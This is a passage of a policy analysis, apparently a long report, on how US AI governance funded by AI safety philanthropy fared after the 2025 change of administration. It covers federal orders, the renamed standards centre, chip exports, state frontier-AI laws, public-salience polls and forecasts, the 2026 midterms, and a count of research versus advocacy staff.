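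Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and help smaller ones, which wouldn't have to follow them. Many experts disputed this, because a large company can more easily afford lawyers and testers. Levine had the better argument about the executive order at first, because a small company training models with far fewer than 10^26 operations had nothing to report under the main threshold. A licensing system, however, could have burdened a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

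Defenders of the network also said it was making up for Washington's shortage of staff who understood technology, and both supporters and critics told Politico that this shortage had contributed a lot to the network's growth. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said government offices would ideally employ their own specialists, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them. Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, rejected the idea that studying catastrophic risks kept analysts from studying present harms.

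The shortage was real, but it doesn't answer the complaint about influence, because it made each funded expert more powerful as well as more useful. An office with only one AI specialist tends to see the subject as that person does, whereas with ten it can ignore one whose views it finds odd. The White House of 2023 had more choice of advisers than most congressional offices, since company executives, academics and other think tanks were keen to advise it. It still asked RAND for help, but left out the licences that RAND's leaders wanted.

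## What survived the US policy reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration had no obligation to the funders, fellows and think tanks that helped shape some of Biden's AI policy, so its choices show how well their work could last without friendly officials to protect it.

### The revocation and the orders that followed

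Trump cancelled 78 of his predecessor's actions in a single order, and Biden's AI order is number 59 on the list (Federal Register, 2025). The opening of Trump's order criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but doesn't mention AI. Still, Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the AI order, so Trump would probably have revoked it even if he had kept the others.

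Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made global dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal, and write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. Revoking Biden's order therefore didn't automatically undo the work agencies had already finished. The White House budget office, for instance, had to rewrite two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, but the new versions, from April 2025, still required agencies to name a chief AI officer and take extra care with high-risk uses.

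Developers' duty to report their training plans and test results disappeared, though it had never been secure. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but didn't finalize it before Biden left office.

The Action Plan of July 2025 restored more of the earlier agenda than the revocation suggested. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan called for the government's AI testing centre to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models. The plan also recommended location checks on advanced chips, to keep them out of hostile countries, and called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen their orders. Muehlhauser's list of April 2023 included security features in chips, and Alstott had recommended screening orders for synthetic genetic material to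 the Senate that September. But both ideas also appealed to people who worried about China or biological attacks and had no opinion on transformative AI, so the White House could easily have found them elsewhere.

In June 2026 Trump signed an AI security order of his own, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it in May.

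Trump's order uses a test of ability instead of Biden's compute threshold, and companies can choose whether to take part. Even so, about 16 months after dropping compulsory reports, the government again wanted to know what the most capable models could do.

### One office under three names

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and argue against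 burdensome regulation abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, in a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), saw its core mission continuing with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

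MacKenzie was right about the testing. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It still ran a group of government experts on AI and national security that the institute had set up in November 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the new agreements as a change of direction by the White House, but the law firm DWT (2026) points out that the testing process dates from the Biden administration.

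Some projects continued through the change. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale had proposed the partnership after its dealings with the original institute, and the two sides announced it in February 2025. The government chose chemistry. When Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, the models usually answered even when they had recognised that the information could be used for harm.

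Later events have also supported Carvao's worry about accountability. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. One director had lasted only days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after being selected, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money.

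In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the centre's third name. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord on the same occasion. Trump wanted companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but by November his administration hadn't said how it would check that they did.

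Britain's AI Safety Institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and still publishes test results. CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Neither body has its own statute, so legal protection can't explain why the British institute fared better. A better explanation is that British ministers of both parties wanted the institute and funded it. But Labour was never hostile to it, so its survival is less impressive than CAISI's.

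In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) lists threats for the centre to study, such as tampering with models, and keeps the centre's agreements with developers voluntary.

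### Chip exports

In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The older controls on sales to China lasted longer but became weaker. In April 2025 the department blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and then let sales resume that summer. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, but not Nvidia's newest generation of chips, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

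The Department of Commerce also authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The 2022 licensing system therefore outlasted the administration that created it, but officials used it to bargain as well as to restrict sales. CSET's research could help officials target the controls but couldn't ensure that the president supported them.

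### Attempts to override state laws

Congress passed no broad AI law under Biden, so states wrote their own. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, had objected to the ban. A compromise collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and musicians, withdrew her support. Much of the opposition that saved the state laws had little to do with the fear of catastrophe that motivated AI safety funders. Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban in that year's defence bill and failed again.

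Trump then tried to pre-empt state laws, meaning to override them with federal authority, without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the main steps:

- In December 2025 Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
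- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard with few burdens.
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws this way. But legal pressure may work without a court victory. Colorado's 2024 act imposed duties on people who build or use AI for important decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The lawsuits weren't the only reason, since Colorado's governor had wanted changes ever since he signed the original.

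Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, looked for a compromise. Their June 2026 draft would have put existing federal programmes into law and overridden some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rules that protect people better than the federal ones. The choice between these versions matters a great deal because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly cover those three areas.

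### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at such a law failed. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and he said this could give the public a false sense of security.

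The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the official sponsors of SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is an organisation that promotes it and often helps to draft it. Open Philanthropy's grant had gone to the center itself, a charity separate from the lobbying arm.

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, to study the problem. In June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener revised a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow much of their advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. Developers must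 also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's requirements for audits and a shutdown ability.

One of SB 53's sponsors was the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead used to work at Open Philanthropy. This shows that someone from the funders' network worked on the law, but not which words he was responsible for.

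California's experience supports both sides of the dispute about slow research. The campaign for SB 1047 failed to produce a bill that Governor Newsom would sign, and an expert study later helped to produce one. But Newsom might never have commissioned the study if the campaign hadn't gotten SB 1047 through the legislature.

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53, then signed it that December, little more than a week after Trump's order threatening states. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, includes an audit requirement, which California had dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster,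 reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

### What lasted, by form

| Form | Built before 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Compulsory reports from developers | Repealed; voluntary early access began in 2026 |
| Agency office | US AI Safety Institute | Altered: two new names, narrower remit |
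| Agency rule | Chip controls on China | Kept but loosened |
| Statute | NIST's risk management framework | Kept, though the Action Plan called for edits |
| Statute | National AI Advisory Committee | Dormant |
| Voluntary agreement | Model testing with OpenAI and Anthropic | Altered and extended to other companies |
| Trained staff | Horizon fellows and alumni | Mostly kept in policy jobs; number in government unpublished |
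| Published idea | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Dropped federally, revived in California |

The advisory committee shows that a statute alone does not keep an institution working. Congress created the committee in 2020, but an administration can leave such a body idle, and gabsherm lists it among the channels for outside expertise that are no longer active. Staff losses followed the change of president too. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, left when Biden did, and the AI Safety Institute's director left within weeks. Someone placed close to a president has influence only while that presidency lasts, whereas a fellow who becomes a career official or committee aide may stay.

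One change of government can't establish that executive orders are fragile and voluntary agreements are strong. The order contained the compulsory duties and the agreements were optional, so an administration that disliked regulation would have treated them differently whatever their legal form. Party matters too, because a president who wants to cancel his predecessor's work will start with the documents his predecessor signed. Researchers would need several reversals, including one from a Republican to a Democrat, to separate these explanations. The next such test could come in 2029, when a new president will decide whether to keep Trump's AI orders.

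### Constituencies and investment

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He argued that passing a reform does little to secure it, because the groups that lost will try again to defeat it once the public has stopped watching. In his theory, a reform is more likely to last if it weakens or transforms those groups, and if people make investments that would lose their value without it.

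After deregulating airlines in 1978, Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes. New airlines challenged the old ones, and the survivors spent heavily on hub airports that suited an open market, so few of them had reason to want the old system back. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it left in place the lobbyists and committees that had produced them, and Congress later gradually added new tax breaks.

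Patashnik's theory explains part of what happened to AI policy. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months and never led to a final reporting rule. Companies therefore had little reason to build anything around it, and nobody stood to lose much when Trump revoked it. Developers had more to lose if model testing ended, because they had assigned staff to work with the institute and gained a contact in government who understood their models. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to put the institute into law. OpenAI was again asking for more money and support for it in 2026.

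Trump could have ended both the order and the institute without Congress, so their legal form can't fully explain why only one survived. But the institute's work also fitted the new administration's concern about China, which might have been enough to save it. The chip controls fit the theory's pessimistic side better. They left Nvidia with billions of dollars to gain from looser rules and plenty of money to argue for them, much like the lobbyists who outlasted the tax reform.

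Anyone who knows which policies survived can nearly always find a group that wanted them, so predicting what happens to Illinois's audit requirement would be a more convincing test. If Patashnik is right, firms that hire and train auditors for the 2028 deadline should lobby to keep the audits, and repeal should be harder in 2032 than in 2027. If a well-established auditing industry fails to protect the requirement, his theory will look weaker.

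State laws may also give large developers a reason to want a federal one. A company that must follow three state laws could save money if Congress replaced them with one. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but called for mandatory national requirements in September 2026. Industry support for a federal law would make some form of regulation more durable but put the state laws at risk.

### How grantees adapted

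Funded groups changed their arguments more than the subjects they worked on. CSET and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported, both sent recommendations to the White House as it prepared the Action Plan. When the plan came out, IAPS researchers praised its proposals on incident response, military AI and monitoring foreign projects. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, another grantee, welcomed the section on testing frontier models for national security risks. These groups had studied such subjects under Biden and could now present them as matters of security and competition with China.

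Such flexibility helps an organisation keep its access, but a group that praises the parts of a plan it likes may become reluctant to criticise the rest. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether it has changed its priorities or only its vocabulary.

Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, offers a way to judge such choices. She advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and had watched governments lose interest between the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of early 2025. She suggests persuading people that safety matters, finding policies that also serve other goals, and preparing proposals for when interest returns. She insists that the other goals be genuine. A licensing scheme relabelled as industrial policy would fail this standard, but testing models for their ability to help with cyberattacks meets it, because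 a government with no interest in transformative AI would still want the results.

Other parts of the network moved to the states or prepared for another change of power. The Secure AI Project worked on SB 53 while Washington was trying to ban state AI laws. When Coefficient Giving hired Watney in 2026, it said it wanted support that would outlast a change of government, which also looks like a response to what happened to Biden's order.

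### Whether haste was to blame

One reading of these events is that people in a hurry settled for executive action and lost it at the next election. The best example is the requirement that developers send the government their test results, which might still be in force if the same people had spent 2023 building support in both parties for a modest statute.

Congress might never have passed that statute, however. It held hearings and forums on AI in 2023 but passed nothing comparable, so the realistic alternative to a fragile order was probably no order. Alstott and Matheny had taken their proposals to the Senate before Biden signed his order, so they weren't relying on the White House alone.

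Acting quickly also had some value for anyone who thought in 2023 that transformative AI might arrive before 2025. They could reasonably prefer 15 months of weak reporting to a better law in 2027. The order was worth much less to someone who expected transformative AI in 2040, unless it led to something else.

According to the second reading, the earlier work did shape later policy. The training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations went from an appendix in *Frontier AI Regulation* to Biden's order, then to SB 1047 and SB 53. State law now also requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, which had been proposals in policy papers and voluntary promises. Some of the people who worked on these laws came from organisations that the funders had supported.

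The evidence for this reading is stronger for ideas than for people, because anyone can compare two texts but nobody has published a count of the alumni who worked on each bill. Even for ideas, credit is hard to assign. Wiener's staff could have copied the threshold from the order without reading the paper, in which case the hasty executive action spread the idea. The agenda's weaker measures also lasted best. Licensing never became law, and California gave up compulsory audits and shutdown powers to get SB 53 signed. Like Biden's order, SB 53 mainly makes companies disclose information, and it gives the state no power to block the release of a dangerous model.

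## Polls and forecasts of when AI would become a major political issue

When Illinois adopted its audit law in July 2026, fewer than one American in 200 named technology as the country's most important problem. Funders who pay for specialists and draft policies before most politicians care about AI are relying partly on a prediction of when it will become a major political issue. It is hard to tell whether they were right, because people can worry about AI and still give it little weight when they vote.

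### Concern and salience

Pollsters measure concern by naming an issue and asking people how they feel about it. Salience is the importance people give an issue relative to others, so a good measure has to let them choose a different issue. For its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" People answer in their own words and can name several problems. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology".

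In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, with nearly all of the increase in the first nine months after ChatGPT's release. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A month earlier, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned about AI threatening human survival. Among U.S. workers, 27% worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

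Few people mention AI unprompted. When Gallup asked Americans each month from March to September 2026 to name the country's most important problem, no more than 1% named technology, and in four of the seven months less than 0.5% did. In September, 31% named an economic problem, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 10% named immigration.

An issue can matter politically even when few people name it as the most important problem, though. According to Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*, 61% of Americans worried "a great deal" about healthcare in March 2026, more than about any of the 15 other issues listed. In the same month, only 3% named healthcare as the most important problem. In September, 1% named abortion, the same share as technology, although American politicians have fought over abortion for decades.

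Gallup's categories may also understate AI's importance. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment", and someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill might answer "the cost of living". Gallup would not count either answer under technology.

Other measures fall between the two. Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters*, a prediction market about the 2028 election, ranks issues by the share of people who call them extremely or very important. This resembles a concern question because people can rate every issue highly, so AI could rank in the top five while still scoring 1% in Gallup's series.

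### Forecasts that can be scored

The best test comes from a survey that the website AI Digest opened in December 2024. It asked what share of Americans would identify "computers/technology advancement" as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Under the rule in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, the answer was the average of Gallup's latest four monthly results.

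Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the share was 0.625%, up from an average of 0.38% in the last four months of 2024. The median forecast was 2%, about five times that average. Forecasters who gave figures above 5% tended to expect job losses and safety worries to draw the public's attention.

AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through X and its newsletter, and they were not typical Americans. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their views were much like those of people who find the short-window argument persuasive. They overestimated how prominent AI would be as a public issue, but underestimated its revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue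 of $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

Short AI timelines don't fully explain the mistake. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organization's staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo, did particularly well on the salience question. Kokotajlo expects fast AI progress, so he evidently kept his forecasts about the technology separate from those about the public.

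Two smaller forecasts on the site Metaculus were closer, but both were still nearly twice the result. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* shows an estimate of 1.15%. A group of ten forecasters gave 1.24% in February 2025 (Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, 2025).

At least one forecast was too low. In December 2025, a related market listed on Manifold's page for *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* gave a 22% chance that the share would reach 1% before the year ended. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, put that month's figure at 1%.

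| Forecast | Date made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a major topic in the 2024 presidential debates (Manifold) | September 2024 | 8% and 9% chance, in two markets | It wasn't |
| Share naming technology, late 2025 (AI Digest survey) | From December 2024 | 2% | 0.625% |
| Same question (Metaculus, ten forecasters) | February 2025 | 1.24% | 0.625% |
| Share naming technology reaches 1% in 2025 (Manifold) | December 2025 | 22% chance | It did |
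| AI is a central issue in the 2026 midterms (Manifold) | March and May 2026 | 42%, then 49% chance | Depends on the definition |
| Share naming technology, December 2026 (Cotra) | Around the start of 2026 | 2% | 1% in September |
| Share naming AI or technology, January 2028 (Metaculus) | August 2025 and July 2026 | 19.3%, then 11.7% | Due in 2028 |

The yes-or-no forecasts can be graded with a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 8% forecast on the debates scores 0.08² = 0.006, which is excellent, but it was made after the first debate had taken place. The 22% forecast scores (1 − 0.22)² = 0.61, which is poor. Two scores are too few to show whether traders are good at predicting AI politics.

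Manifold's midterms market shows how vague wording can make a forecast useless. The market's probability that AI would be "a central issue" was 42% in March 2026 and 49% in May, but the polls taken after the election support either answer, depending on what "central" means.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% chose AI or data centers, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Staffers from the two parties chose AI at nearly the same rate, so the low figure wasn't just one party's wishful thinking.

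The forecasts for 2028 are much higher. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) had an estimate of 19.3% for January 2028, which had fallen to 11.7% by July 2026. One reason forecasters gave for a low number was that technology had stayed below half a percent despite the previous three years of AI news.

Even 11.7% would put AI slightly above immigration's share in September 2026. AI's share would have to grow about twelvefold in 16 months, which seems unlikely without a crisis. But Gallup's figures can move quickly during one. The share of respondents naming an economic problem rose from 38% in January 2008 to 77% that November.

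### What funders expected before ChatGPT

Every forecast in the table was made after ChatGPT's release, so none tests the bets that funders made in 2019. People were already asking similar questions before the release. For example, Metaculus' *By 2030, will at least 1% of Gallup respondents report* (2021) was about problems relating to space, and 44 forecasters put the chance at 6.5%.

In its explanation of the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy predicted that demand for government action would grow as AI progressed. Demand did grow, but the prediction gave no date or probability, so it would have been correct whether the growth came in 2023 or 2043.

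The lack of a date matters little for CSET, because a think tank can be useful whenever political interest grows, but it matters more for a campaign or a class of fellows timed for a particular Congress. If the funder doesn't write down how likely that Congress is to act, nobody can later tell good judgement from luck. A grant memo could include a forecast such as "30% chance that Congress requires frontier developers to report test results by the end of 2028". After 20 or 30 grants, the funder could see whether it tends to expect political openings too early.

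Cotra's forecasts come closest to this practice. She made her predictions for 2025 while working at Open Philanthropy, and later reported that her forecast for salience had been somewhat too high. For December 2026, Planned Obsolescence gives a median of 2%, with an 80% chance that the share won't exceed 7%. Cotra would rather forecast AI's rank among issues, but knew of no regular poll that measures it.

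Close observers can misjudge even the next day. On the last Monday of the 2025 fight over banning state AI laws, the editor of the newsletter Transformer wrote that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". The ban was dead less than 24 hours later, as he admitted in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. This fits Saad's (2026) finding in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities just before the election.

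Polls taken after the vote seem to conflict. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who said AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. But in *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

Both figures can be right. Cygnal was looking for what drove a person's vote, so AI competed with inflation and Trump. The exit poll asked about AI directly, and a voter can call several things major factors. The exit poll question also included data centers, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to what AI models can do. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

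Local votes are better evidence of salience because people had to act on their opinions. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests related to data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

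Some observers think AI had a larger effect. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships long held by Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

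The numbers offered for this view are weak evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 strong supporters of AI among 15 defeated House Republicans. This count proves little without the same figure for the Republicans who kept their seats, since Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centers. The defeated Republicans might have lost simply because it was a bad year for their party. A comparison of Republicans who supported data centers with Republicans in similar districts who opposed them would be more convincing.

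Much of this attention also had little to do with the dangers AI safety funders worry about. Voters complained more about electricity bills, water and noisy changes in their towns than about whether frontier models had been tested. A legislature could satisfy many of them by limiting construction. This resembles Leicht's worry that the first AI issue to catch the public's attention might be the wrong one.

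Even so, many people expect the new Congress to take up AI. Hashim thinks the election made strong AI legislation much more likely. Representative Lori Trahan, who is working on a federal AI bill, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Democrats can't wait until 2028. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that members had already put forward a rush of proposals before the vote, and that the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had backed a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

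A law is still far from certain. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect Democratic factions to disagree over the details, and President Trump can veto whatever they agree on. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. None of the post-election predictions included a probability, so they will be hard to grade in 2028.

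### One window or several

Washington's attention to AI has risen at least three times since ChatGPT.

The first rise lasted about 18 months, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to May 2024. It was strongest from May to November 2023, when Congress held hearings, Biden signed his executive order on AI and Britain hosted its AI safety summit. Companies described themselves as "pro-regulation" that year, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. By May 2024, when the Senate's AI working group was the top story in Transformer, the group had produced a roadmap but no bill.

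Legislators caused the second themselves by proposing a federal ban on state AI laws. It lasted from May to the start of July 2025, though the same dispute returned at the end of the year.

The third rise grew out of campaign money, data centers and fears about jobs. Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025. By the first primaries of 2026, it and a rival network were competing over AI candidates, as Transformer reported in March. The Hugging Face incident followed in July and the midterms in November. By December 2026, the rise had lasted at least nine months and showed no sign of ending.

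These dates mark when politicians and donors were active on AI. Counts of news stories or internet searches might show more rises in attention, or different ones.

The political attention AI received in 2023 faded without a major federal law, but it returned within about a year, which doesn't fit the idea of one brief window. Congress did not move on from AI, as some people had feared it would after dealing with the issue once. Recurring openings also strengthen the case for slower projects.

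There are signs of a lasting rise as well. Pew's measure of concern jumped in 2023 and had not fallen back two years later. Industry spending has also kept rising. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in one quarter of 2025, up from $80,000 in the same quarter of 2024. Companies that have hired lobbyists have reasons to stay involved after media attention fades, as do donors who have built political networks.

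Technology stayed around 1% or lower throughout Gallup's series, so the series shows neither windows nor a rise. Governments still adopted Biden's order, California's SB 53 and the Illinois audit law during those years. A funder who waited to prepare until AI became a top public concern would have missed all three.

The record covers only four years, and AI improved quickly throughout them. Attention might have returned because political issues regularly resurface, or only because AI kept making news. If progress stalled, the openings might stop appearing.

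The subject also changed each time. In 2023 Congress heard a lot about catastrophic risk and licensing. In 2025 it argued over whether states could regulate AI, and in 2026 voters were mostly angry about data centers. A licensing bill drafted for the 2023 debate would have been of little use in 2025. A particular policy may therefore not get a second window, even though windows for AI policy in general have recurred.

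## Staff and budget counts: research against advocacy and placement

Funders who thought political windows were brief had a reason to pay for people who could use one immediately, such as lobbyists and experts already working in government, because researchers might finish too late. The disputed hypothesis is that this urgency favoured advocacy and placement over slower research. If it did, payrolls and grant records should show it.

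### The 2025 staff count

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, the head of an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He listed the organisations he knew from three years in the field, then read their websites and some LinkedIn profiles. He included people only if their public profiles said they worked on AI governance, and he sorted them by these rules:

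- Job titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" made someone a researcher. Titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" made someone an advocate.
- He divided managers according to what their staff did, and support staff according to their organisation's mix of work. People who seemed to work on AI governance part of the time counted as half.
- He counted organisations based in the United States, apart from staff whose titles showed that they worked on another region.
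- He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical safety researchers, and groups that mainly recruit people, raise money, build the field or run conferences.
- He also left out people who oppose any governance of AI, the 22 staff of the forecasting group Epoch AI, and the ten staff of CAIP itself, which was running out of money.

He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He was confident that applying his rules perfectly would give a ratio between 3 and 4.

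Other reasonable assumptions change the ratio without reversing it. Many researchers also brief officials, so Green-Lowe tried assuming that all researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8. Treating all ten CAIP staff as advocates would lower the original ratio to 3.1, while adding the 64 research posts he mentions at three British organisations would raise it to 4.8.

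Readers can't check the individual judgements, because Green-Lowe didn't publish the list of names. He said that some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, and offered to show the list to people with a good reason. He also had a stake in the answer, since most of the field's institutional donors had turned CAIP down and he was arguing that they should move money from research to advocacy. But leaving out Epoch AI and the British groups made his case look weaker, which is some reason to trust him.

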